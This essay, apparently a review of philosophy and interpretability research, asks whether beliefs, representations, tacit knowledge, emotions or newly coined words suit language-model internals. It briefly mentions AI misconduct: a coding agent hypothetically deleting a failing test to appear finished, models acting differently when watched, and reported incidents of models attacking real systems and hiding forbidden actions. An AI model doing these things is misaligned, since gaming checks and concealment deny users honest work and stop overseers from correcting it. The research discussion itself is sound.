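- **Written reasoning** already consists of sentences and may state goals, but it can leave out or misreport what led to the answer.

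Chalmers also raises problems that better tools alone wouldn't solve. Someone who believes it is raining arguably also believes it is raining or snowing, it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end, so a log has to be limited to active or important attitudes. Many philosophers think the content of a belief also depends on the believer's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, people on a distant planet use "water" for a different liquid that looks the same, so their beliefs are about that liquid even if everything inside their heads matches ours. Chalmers suggests either giving the logger facts about the environment or having it record descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

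The most difficult problem may be that no complete theory explains what gives an internal state its content. Theories based on the information a state carries work fairly well for perception. Theories based on how a system uses the state work better for abstract concepts but often leave several interpretations open. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test. It may want working code and believe that the test is faulty, or it may want to appear finished and believe that nobody will check. Both pairs of attitudes explain the deletion, and a safety researcher would want to know which is correct. To tell from the activations, the researcher would already need to know which internal states count as the belief and the desire.

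### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Someone who takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance treats a system as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. They don't need to find a belief inside the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) repeats his example of a chess program, whose next move is often easier to predict by assuming that the program wants to protect its queen than by working through its code. The predictions are usually only approximate. According to *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), the stance can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves in chess.

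If predictions based on beliefs and desires succeed, the behaviour must have some order that makes them succeed. Dennett explains what it takes for this order to be real with a picture of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no choice per dot. If the dots form black and white bars with a few errors, describing the bars and listing the errors is shorter. Dennett says that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. With enough errors, describing the bars and errors is no shorter than listing every dot, so the pattern no longer exists.

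The same test can apply to a belief. Suppose someone tells a model that Anna's meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, then asks it 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether she is free on Tuesday afternoon. Recording the answers one by one takes 100 bits. We could instead say that the model believes the meeting is on a certain day and wants to answer truthfully, and then list the exceptions. Specifying one of seven days takes 3 bits, giving the number of exceptions takes 7, and identifying each exception takes 7 more. With 4 exceptions, the total is 38 bits. With 13, it is 101, which is longer than the list of answers, though a more efficient code could leave room for more exceptions. The reader also has to know how to work out answers from a belief, but can use the same knowledge for every other belief.

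The attribution also lets us predict the model's behavior in cases outside the data. If someone now asks the model to book Anna's train, we would expect it to choose one that arrives in time on Thursday. We couldn't predict this from the list of 100 answers alone.

By the same standard, the attribution "it believes the passage is French" does only moderately well in Anthropic's experiment with the Spanish passage. It predicts which language and author the model will name, but not that the model will continue writing in Spanish. Dennett's view allows for such cases because a pattern can be real even if it is imperfect. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful for calculating how objects move even though they are not parts of those objects. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but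 has no use.

Millhouse (2021) objects that this leaves it unclear how real beliefs are. He proposes to assess how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern, and counts the pattern as well instantiated if a short program can interpret the system that way. This requirement is stricter, and serves much the same purpose as the limits researchers place on maps in causal abstraction.

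### Why looking inside is not enough

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that current searches for beliefs inside models are too fragile. Researchers typically list what a belief does, look for an internal state that does these things, and conclude that it is a belief, but other states may do them too.

One alternative to belief is acceptance. During a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and reason and act accordingly, without believing it. A probe that separates true from false statements could give the same result for accepted statements as for believed ones. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the practical stakes. For example, the lawyer might be unwilling to bet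 her own money on her client's innocence. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make such distinctions.

Friedman and Duede find a similar problem with intentions. Anthropic researchers found that Claude selects a rhyming word before writing the second line of a couplet. The philosopher Williams noted that a word the model didn't use could still influence the line, and took this as evidence that the model lacks the kind of commitment human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that leaves another open. The finding is therefore compatible with either description, and only a wider range of behaviour could help decide between them.

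Friedman and Duede base their approach on neuroscience research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals applied across the whole body. They realised that prey produces much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a mechanism for filtering them. Friedman and Duede want researchers to study language models in the same way, by varying the instructions, tools, earlier conversation and training, and using what they observe to decide what to look for inside the models.

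Friedman and Duede recommend a study by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for opinions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as which kind of cutlery to use. After the models read documents or took part in debates, both their opinions and their choices changed. Friedman and Duede say this finding is useful even if models have no beliefs, so they aren't defending Dennett's view. Dennett would probably say that if opinions and choices go together reliably enough, there is nothing more to having the belief.

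Their criticism of isolated probes is convincing, but behaviour can mislead as well. They acknowledge that a system may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it, so its activations may reveal something that its behaviour hides. The two kinds of evidence work best together. For example, researchers could find a pattern that seems to encode the day of Anna's meeting, check that it changes with the evidence but not with how serious a mistake would be, and then alter it to see whether the model's answers and its train bookings change together.

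### Whether folk psychology is a false theory

In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that folk psychology is an empirical theory and may well be false. He said that it explains very little about sleep, memory, learning or mental illness, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and fits poorly with neuroscience. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and later concluded that it did not exist. Churchland thought that beliefs and desires might also turn out not to exist, a position known as eliminative materialism.

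The objection is arguably stronger for language models than for people. Folk psychology has a long record of predicting what people will do but only a short one with models, whose structure and training are very different from ours.

Dennett can reply that he never expected beliefs to correspond to separate structures in the brain, so failing to find them would not refute him. On his view, beliefs are real patterns in behaviour as long as attributing them lets us describe that behaviour compactly and predict it. This reply works only where the predictions succeed, and people can reasonably disagree about how many errors to tolerate before looking for a better theory.

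Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude, and proposes replacing them with "generalised propositional attitudes". These include map-like representations that don't have the structure of sentences, and they don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have a goal. He thinks some notions of this kind are indispensable. Someone who knew a model's whole algorithm could predict its actions without these notions, but might not understand why the model acted as it did, and would miss what different cases have in common.

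This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal to Churchland. If researchers revise the attitudes far enough, they will have a new theory that uses some old words. Chalmers does expect some form of one principle to survive, namely that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it wants, because this is plausibly part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. If models regularly violated this principle, it would be unclear what it meant to say that they have beliefs and desires.

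### Mental words with disclaimers

Even if the vocabulary is useful to philosophers, it may mislead everyone else. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) objects to AI researchers' use of words that have both a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. The everyday meaning attracts attention and funding, and researchers can retreat to the technical one when challenged. The paper calls this practice "glosslighting".

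LaCroix and colleagues give the example of a well-known 2022 paper about prompting models to write out intermediate steps. The paper leaves open whether the models are really reasoning, but its title says that the method "elicits reasoning". Another paper uses words such as "thought" and "deception", and adds a footnote denying that these imply consciousness or equivalence with humans. LaCroix and colleagues argue that such wording will foreseeably be misunderstood, and that scare quotes and footnotes don't remove the researchers' responsibility for this. They don't claim that the researchers intend to deceive anyone. Their list of suspect terms includes "beliefs", "preferences" and "goals".

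The charge seems fair where a paper makes a claim in its title and withdraws it in a footnote. It applies less to Goldstein and Levinstein, who ask whether models have beliefs in the ordinary sense and say they don't know the answer. It applies more to Chalmers, because he introduces generalised attitudes partly to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds. A reader who hears that a model has a goal will probably imagine something more than a thermostat has. Anyone who uses the word in this weaker sense should say, where the claim appears, which of its usual implications they are dropping.

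However, a word can mislead the public and still be accurate. LaCroix and colleagues recall advice from the 1970s that helps with both misleading and inaccurate words. The computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested that programmers call part of a program something like "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND", and then see whether they could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. Researchers could likewise give a neutral label to a pattern they suspect is a belief, and call it a belief only after it has passed the relevant tests.

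### The tendency to see minds

People also attribute minds to things very easily. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers who watched triangles and a circle move around a screen described pursuit, conflict and escape. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues think that fluent language strengthens this tendency, because until recently almost anything that could hold a varied conversation was a person.

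The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who argue that models have beliefs and desires, reply that the illusion of a mind soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with current models. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more consistent performance might only make the illusion more convincing. They are right that a lasting impression is weak evidence that models have beliefs. But the human tendency to see minds doesn't show that models lack beliefs either, since people would have the same impression whether or not it was true.

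Freire and colleagues accept the intentional stance as a practical strategy, and say that it implies nothing about the real nature of the system. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett makes the stronger claim that successful predictions depend on a pattern that really exists. Making the predictions in advance and comparing them with those of a simpler explanation is therefore a sensible guard against wishful interpretation. For instance, a model might choose a Thursday train for Anna only because Thursday was the last day anyone mentioned. If someone then mentions a dentist's appointment on Friday before asking for the booking, this simpler explanation predicts a Friday train, while an explanation based on beliefs and desires still predicts a Thursday one.

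## The case for terms from cognitive science and neuroscience

We can explain why a model books a Thursday train for Anna by saying that a pattern in the activations tracks the day of the meeting, and that later layers use this pattern when the model chooses a train. This explanation doesn't mention beliefs. Cognitive scientists explain many human abilities in the same way. To follow a sentence, a listener has to work out which words belong together, and one common explanation is that the brain builds a parse tree, a record of the sentence's grammatical structure. The parse tree is a sub-personal representation rather than one of the listener's beliefs.

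Some philosophers and AI researchers want to describe language models in terms from cognitive science and neuroscience. They hope this will let them explain particular abilities without first deciding whether a model has beliefs.

### Explaining one ability at a time

In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman sets out four conditions that are together enough for a state inside a system to represent something:

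1. the state carries information about the thing;
2. the system can use that information;
3. using it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, meaning behaviour that holds up when circumstances change a little;
4. the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A paper map of Toronto meets these conditions when a driver uses it to navigate, but not when someone only uses it to wipe up a spill. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the inks, because nothing the driver does depends on that information.

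The information in the first condition is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state R reduces uncertainty about the feature z: I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R). Here H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Suppose a square on a game board is equally likely to hold a black or a white disc, so the uncertainty is one bit. A state that always matches the disc carries one bit about it, and a state that varies independently of the disc carries none. Yetman requires only that the mutual information be greater than zero, which is true of almost any state, so whether a state counts as a representation depends mostly on the other conditions.

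Harding ties a representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman ties it to a kind of behaviour, because one representation can explain many actions of that kind. A map of Toronto, for example, explains how a driver can get between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Without the map, each journey would need its own explanation.

Yetman leaves open whether a model's representations are about the world or only about text, and whether any of them are beliefs. Leaving these questions open makes the view easier to defend than one that attributes beliefs, but they are some of the most interesting questions.

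### Maps and look-up tables

The main alternative is that a model works like a look-up table, which lists inputs with the right outputs. A model with billions of parameters could store a very large table. But a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give 13 × 12, whereas someone who represents the numbers and knows how to multiply can work it out. Researchers can therefore test whether a model relies on a table by giving it inputs unlike those in its training.

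Yetman relies on two such tests. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. They then retrained it on a set of games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. On ordinary games, 99.98% of the retrained model's moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the original.

In the other test, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model 60 examples of the number codes that computers use for colours, each with the colour's name. They asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum, and the right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They also reassigned the codes so that every pairing was new but the colours kept the same distances and directions from one another. The model did about as well with these codes, at 36%, but scored 13% when the pairings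 were shuffled at random. Memorised pairings would have helped little with the reassigned codes, so the model had probably learned the structure of the colour space.

Some critics propose a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs together. Suppose a translation program has stored the French *chaton* for "kitten". When it meets the new word "kitty", it gives the same answer because the two words share three pairs of letters. Yetman replies that such groups are themselves representations of features of the input. This seems right, but it concedes something to the critics, because the program represents only letter pairs. "Kitchen" also shares three pairs with "kitten", so the program would mistranslate it as *chaton*.

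Good performance on new inputs doesn't prove that a system uses a representation, either. Yetman imagines a driver who gets to her children's school by a route she has never driven. She may have a map in her head, but she may also have tried every road, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Models can have similar habits. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, tended to judge that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. By that rule, "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". The rule worked on common tests but failed on one where word overlap didn't predict the answer.

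*Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) gives another reason to look inside language models. When a child or a crow passes a test of intelligence, psychologists can draw on evolutionary biology and studies of the brain, which suggest that the processes behind the behaviour resemble those in an adult human. They have no such evidence for a language model, which learned from vast amounts of internet text and runs on silicon. A test that is good enough for children may therefore be insufficient to show that a model is intelligent.

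Nanda and colleagues (2023) found directions in the Othello model's activations for whether each square held the current player's disc or the opponent's. When they added a vector to flip a disc on the represented board, the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board. But they also found that late in a game the model often computes its move before the state of the board, probably because nearly every empty square is legal by then. The representation explains only some of the model's moves, even within one game, which is a good reason to attribute representations case by case.

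### Tacit knowledge

The Othello model's record of the board lasts only for one game. Models also seem to have lasting information, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) proposes calling some of it tacit knowledge.

The philosopher Martin Davies placed this notion of tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule or fact if it stores it in a form that it looks up, such as a database entry. A system merely conforms to a rule if it behaves as the rule describes, whatever happens inside it. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils. A system with tacit knowledge of a rule doesn't store the rule in a form that it looks up, but it has a single internal cause behind all the outputs that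 the rule covers.

Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, as text does. Inputs that concern the same fact must lead to their outputs through a shared cause. Those inputs must also have a common property that engages this cause. Davies thought typical neural networks would fail the last condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the inputs don't need an identical property as long as the model represents them with nearby vectors, and that language models do this.

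In 2022, Meng and colleagues altered the weights of an MLP block in GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This edit shows how tacit knowledge differs from both a stored list and a belief. The table gives the answers one would expect if the edit had changed an entry in a list of memorised sentences, a piece of tacit knowledge, or a belief.

| Prompt | Memorised sentence | Tacit knowledge | Belief |
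|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| "Rome has a tower called" | no change | possibly no change | the Eiffel Tower |

The results mostly fit tacit knowledge. The edit carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged, but it failed on the last prompt. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could use that belief in both directions. Tacit knowledge has a narrower range of uses, and people can have it without the concepts needed to state it. For instance, many speakers follow grammatical rules they couldn't state.

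Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Edits sometimes fail to carry over to paraphrases, or they affect unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well as editing the part where Meng and colleagues had located the fact. This may weaken the argument more than Budding suggests, because a successful edit could create a new shared cause instead of revealing one the model already used.

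### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz defend a more ambitious term, "understanding", which they take to mean a grasp of how things are connected. They distinguish three tiers of it in language models.

Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which the same thing appears in a model's input. In 2025, Tarng and colleagues identified a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to lines of code that draw eyes.

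State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as "Michael Jordan is a basketball player", and tracks changes. The Othello model is a simple example, since its record of the board has to change with every move.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz point to "grokking", in which a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones right. The network usually becomes simpler at the same time, as one would expect if a rule had replaced many memorised answers. The classic demonstrations used small networks and narrow tasks such as arithmetic, so they show that training can produce a rule, but not how often large language models rely on one.

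A model with a principled understanding of a subject may still use much cruder methods. Researchers have found models reciting training text word for word, relying on how often short sequences of words occur, and using shallow rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz argue that such mechanisms coexist with more sophisticated ones, and that models differ from human cognition in using many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. They therefore prefer to ask which mechanisms produce a particular answer rather than whether models understand.

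Models differ from people partly in degree, since most people also remember some answers, such as 7 × 8, and have to work out others, such as 17 × 8. However, someone who knows the method can use it to check a guess, while in a model a guess and a rule may both add to the scores of possible next words. If so, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model will get a similar question right, because the guess may have produced it.

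### Levels of analysis

People who disagree about vocabulary are sometimes describing different aspects of the same system. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A shopkeeper and a till both add up prices, so they are alike at the computational level. But the shopkeeper may add in decimal while the till adds in binary, and the shopkeeper uses neurons while the till uses electronic circuits.

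Claude answers "Austin" when prompted to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the computational level, the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. At the algorithmic level, it may first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital, or it may have memorised the sentence. At the implementational level, chips multiply tables of numbers.

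"Belief" and "desire" fit best at the computational level, at least for those who, like Dennett, use them to predict behaviour without saying how the system produces it. "Representation" and "tacit knowledge" belong to the algorithmic level, because applying them to a model rules out some ways it could have produced its answer. For example, a model that had only memorised the sentence would give the same answer without representing Texas as an intermediate step.

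The distinction between task and algorithm also helps clarify slogans about language models. In 2021, Bender and colleagues described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Yetman points out that this could describe either the task or the algorithm. It is trivially true of the task, because every language model combines tokens according to how they occur together in text. If it describes the algorithm, it means that models draw on a memorised table, and the Othello and colour results count against that.

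Researchers at Anthropic have also become more interested in studying models at several levels. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now focuses more on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, and on research that characterises "model cognition at different levels of abstraction".

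One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that the team increasingly has to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator may want to know, for example, whether the model represented its target as real or as part of a test. A complete list of the neurons that fired wouldn't answer this unless someone could also explain what those neurons did together.

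Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams were setting research priorities, so their decisions are evidence of what research they find useful, not of how closely models resemble minds.

### What a borrowed term brings with it

Even at the right level, a word from neuroscience may carry assumptions about brains. In global workspace theories, specialised modules compete to put information into a shared store, and signals passing back and forth between brain regions help to keep it there. A transformer has no obvious counterpart to these modules, and while it processes a single token, information passes only forwards through the layers. Many theories of emotion give a central role to the body, which a language model doesn't have. Readers who see these terms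 in a paper about models may assume that the models have such modules, feedback or a body.

Defenders reply that the terms can be defined by function alone. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines information as consciously accessible if it is available for reasoning and for the direct control of action and speech. This definition of access consciousness doesn't require neurons or feedback between brain regions, and the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. The approach is reasonable, and we already use the word "memory" for people, bees and computers, which store information in very different ways.

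But a functional definition should include the functions that made the term useful, and researchers may disagree about what those are. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Gross, 2026) examines Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions". In Gross's account, emotions in people and other animals have two core functions, which are to interpret a situation in its context and to reorganise processing across many systems in response. Gross finds partial support for the first function in Claude. The evidence for the second is mixed, because the model's internal patterns influence its output without the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals.

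Defining emotion by function doesn't answer this objection, because the objection is about function. By the defenders' own standard, a vocabulary that scientists developed for people and other animals fits Claude imperfectly. Listing the missing functions helps when there are few of them, but as the list grows, readers learn more from it than from the word "emotion".

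## The case for new words and new theory

If "emotion" fits a model only with a long list of exceptions, researchers could stop borrowing the word. Some want to coin new words for what they find inside models. Others doubt that words are the right tool and want a mathematical theory that predicts which structures a model will contain. They would use words only to label parts of those structures. The two proposals are compatible but require different work. A new word needs examples and people who use it, while a theory has to make predictions that could turn out wrong.

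### Coining words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for new words roughly as follows:

1. People and models divide up the world differently, so they have different concepts.
2. Understanding a model and controlling it are both matters of communication. People have to be able to refer to the model's concepts and to convey their own.
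3. Existing words stand for human concepts, so using them for a model's concepts hides the differences.
4. People should therefore coin words for machine concepts they need to learn, and teach models new words for human concepts that models lack.

Hewitt and colleagues treat the first step as a premise, but they give examples. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo chose it using a general concept that people still don't have. The evidence from chess is better. In 2023, Schut and colleagues found concepts in the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles, so people can learn at least some of the concepts they lack.

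Hewitt and colleagues expect a model's concepts to differ from human ones even where a human word seems to fit. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment-M", with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. This is good advice, but the label doesn't specify the differences. To identify them, researchers would have to find texts where the neuron's activity doesn't match human readers' judgments.

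New words could also help people convey their own concepts to models. When Hewitt and colleagues asked a Google model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it mostly chose 5 or 7, so they trained a new word that made its guesses more varied. The model may already have had the concept of variety and failed to act on it, so this result doesn't quite show that it lacked the concept.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to express anything, given a long enough description. They reply that long descriptions make communication difficult and can't easily combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Chess players could manage without the word "fork" by saying that one piece attacks two others at once, but they would find it tedious. Convenience is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim in the paper's title, which depends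 on there being concepts that nobody can yet describe at any length.

### How detailed a word should be

Most possible words would be useless. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a word for the exact position of the chairs around someone's table, which hardly anyone would need twice. At the other extreme, "thing" applies to almost everything and so conveys very little.

Hewitt and colleagues think a description of a model can be too detailed or too general to be useful. A record of every calculation in a network is complete, but nobody can understand the network by reading it. Similarly, they say biologists' map of all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* wasn't enough to understand the worm. By contrast, "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a better position" is too general to help anyone control the program or decide when to trust it. A useful word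 covers many cases but still excludes some.

A new word also has to express a concept its users can learn. Hewitt and colleagues borrow this condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with help but not yet alone. Grandmasters were a sensible choice for learning AlphaZero's concepts because they already knew most of what they needed. The right level of detail therefore depends on the people as well as on the model.

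Their test of a new word is whether people can use it to do something. Suppose "good-M" means what a model treats as a good answer, which matches human judgement except that the answers are too long. Users could then ask for an answer that is good-M but short, and see whether they get one. This test is easy to run, but passing it doesn't show that users know what the word refers to, just as bakers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing that it was alive.

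### Concepts with no human counterpart

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider the more radical possibility that models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these "xeno-representations". A model's semantic space, M, contains every distinction that the model represents and uses. The human-interpretable space, H, is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. Xeno-representations are the part of M outside H.

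A xeno-representation would remain unexplained even if the model reported everything relevant it could. A representation doesn't qualify just because we lack a word for what it represents. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can see the difference without having those words. A representation also doesn't qualify just because the model's output doesn't mention it, since it may represent a familiar concept.

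Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with a counting argument. A model whose state consisted of only ten units, each on or off, would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Any way of sorting these states into two groups counts as a property, so there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. Descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters of ordinary text, could cover fewer than one in 16 million of them. If the states formed a continuum, some properties would have no finite description.

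But the same calculation applies to a row of ten light switches, so it doesn't show that a system has alien concepts. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary groupings that play no part in how a system works. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions that people can't describe.

Their point about how researchers search is more persuasive. Probes and differences of means start from categories researchers chose in advance, and researchers tend to judge even the results of sparse autoencoders by whether people can label them. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. If researchers mostly look for familiar concepts, it isn't surprising that they mostly find them. Finding familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence that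 there is little else to find, though it isn't evidence that there is more.

The paper's examples are all hypothetical. In one, a pattern is active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected chord, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "An expectation that is later revised" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be using a more precise distinction that nobody can state.

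To find such a pattern, Pierucci and colleagues would postpone the question of what it means:

1. Researchers look for a structure in the activations that recurs across many prompts and datasets.
2. They change it and measure a chosen outcome, such as which tool the model uses. They compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, and repeat the test on new data, because a search through many patterns and outcomes will find some connections by chance.
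3. They map its relations to other patterns, such as which ones are close to it and which transformations leave it unchanged.
4. They try to describe it in human terms. It is a candidate if the descriptions are poor or keep changing while the structure and its effects stay the same.

The last step is the weakest. Descriptions may fail because a pattern mixes two familiar concepts, or because nobody has thought of the right one yet. A candidate could also stop qualifying once people learn the concept, as the grandmasters did. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and don't claim that any representation is permanently beyond human understanding.

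Researchers have a practical reason to look for internal distinctions that existing terms don't describe. Safety researchers test models for deception, power-seeking and other behaviours they already know how to define. A monitor built around these categories may miss an internal distinction that affects what a model does but matches none of them.

### Descriptions that come from theory

For people who want a theory, the first problem is the word "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that researchers use it for single neurons, directions and parts of circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In an interview about his research organisation, Simplex, the neuroscientist Adam Shai says of the field that "we still don't really know what the thing we are looking for is" (Mahalingam, *Understanding intelligence*,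 2025).

The history of temperature suggests how a theory could help. People could tell hot from cold long before they understood heat, but touch is a poor guide. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because metal draws heat from the hand faster. Thermometers improved on touch, but two that use different liquids can give different readings between their calibration points, because the liquids expand differently as they warm. Comparing the two doesn't show which is right. In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to propose a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance, and physicists later connected temperature with the motion of molecules.

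Researchers who study features are arguably still comparing thermometers. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which the results of sparse autoencoders depended heavily on how researchers had set up the training. By analogy with temperature, a theory of representations would have to provide at least four things:

1. **A definition of a feature** that doesn't depend on the tool someone used to find it.
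2. **Predictions made in advance** about which structures a model will contain and where. Shai, Marzen and colleagues, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this for small transformers.
3. **The conditions under which common assumptions hold**, such as the assumption that features are directions or that few are active at once.
4. **An explanation of why existing words work as well as they do.** The physics of heat explains why touch is usually a fair guide to temperature and why it misleads us about the railing. A theory of representations should similarly predict which texts will make the sentiment neuron disagree with human readers.

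In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is beginning to emerge. They call it "learning mechanics", and want it to derive a network's representations, weights and performance from a description of the network's training. The theory should make quantitative predictions and have clear limits on where it applies. They point out that engineers built steam engines before there was a theory of thermodynamics, so the lack of a theory of deep learning now is no reason to expect there won't be one.

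Theory has so far had more success with training than with representations. For example, it lets developers choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, on a small model and use nearly the same value for a much larger one. Networks with different designs and training data often learn similar representations, which suggests that a general explanation exists, but how similar they look depends on the measure used. Simon and colleagues list the definition of a feature as an open problem.

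Simon and colleagues also concede that learning mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare it to physics, and interpretability to biology. According to IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A theory might predict a circle with seven points, but someone would still have to find out that the points stand for days. A theory that also covered the structure of the training text might make that connection, and Simon and colleagues think such a theory is needed. Even then, people would use words to say what the text was about.

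*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives a theory of when people can understand a model. It defines interpretability relative to a user with a particular formal language and a limited amount of computation. This definition could make the boundary of Pierucci and colleagues' space H more precise. Whether a pattern was interpretable would then depend on who was interpreting it and how much computation they could do.

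### Davidson's objection

It is hard to see how anyone could identify a concept that nobody can express. In *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson used a version of this thought to deny that there could be profoundly different ways of conceptualising the world. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he identified conceptual schemes with sets of languages that translate into one another. A different scheme would then be a language that we couldn't translate into ours.

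But we need to interpret speakers to know that they have a language. Suppose a stranger says "blik" whenever it rains. We take the word to mean "it is raining" because we assume that she is usually right about the weather. If she might be wrong about nearly everything, "blik" could mean anything. So to interpret her, we have to assume that she agrees with us about a lot. If we succeed, we can translate her language, and her scheme isn't so different from ours. If we fail completely, we have no good reason to think she is speaking a language. If we fail only in places, we can't clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference of opinion.

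Xeno-representations seem to face the same dilemma. If people can say what a pattern represents, it belongs in H, and if they can't, it is unclear why they should think it represents anything.

One reply is that researchers have more evidence than Davidson allowed. Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, whereas researchers can also study a model's internal mechanisms. They can locate a pattern, change it and measure the effects without knowing what it means. This answers the worry about identifying the pattern, but not the one about its content. To apply Harding's conditions, researchers have to know which property the pattern carries information about and what would count as misrepresenting it. Pierucci and colleagues themselves require a representation to track some regularity, and it is difficult to show that a pattern does this if nobody can state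 the regularity.

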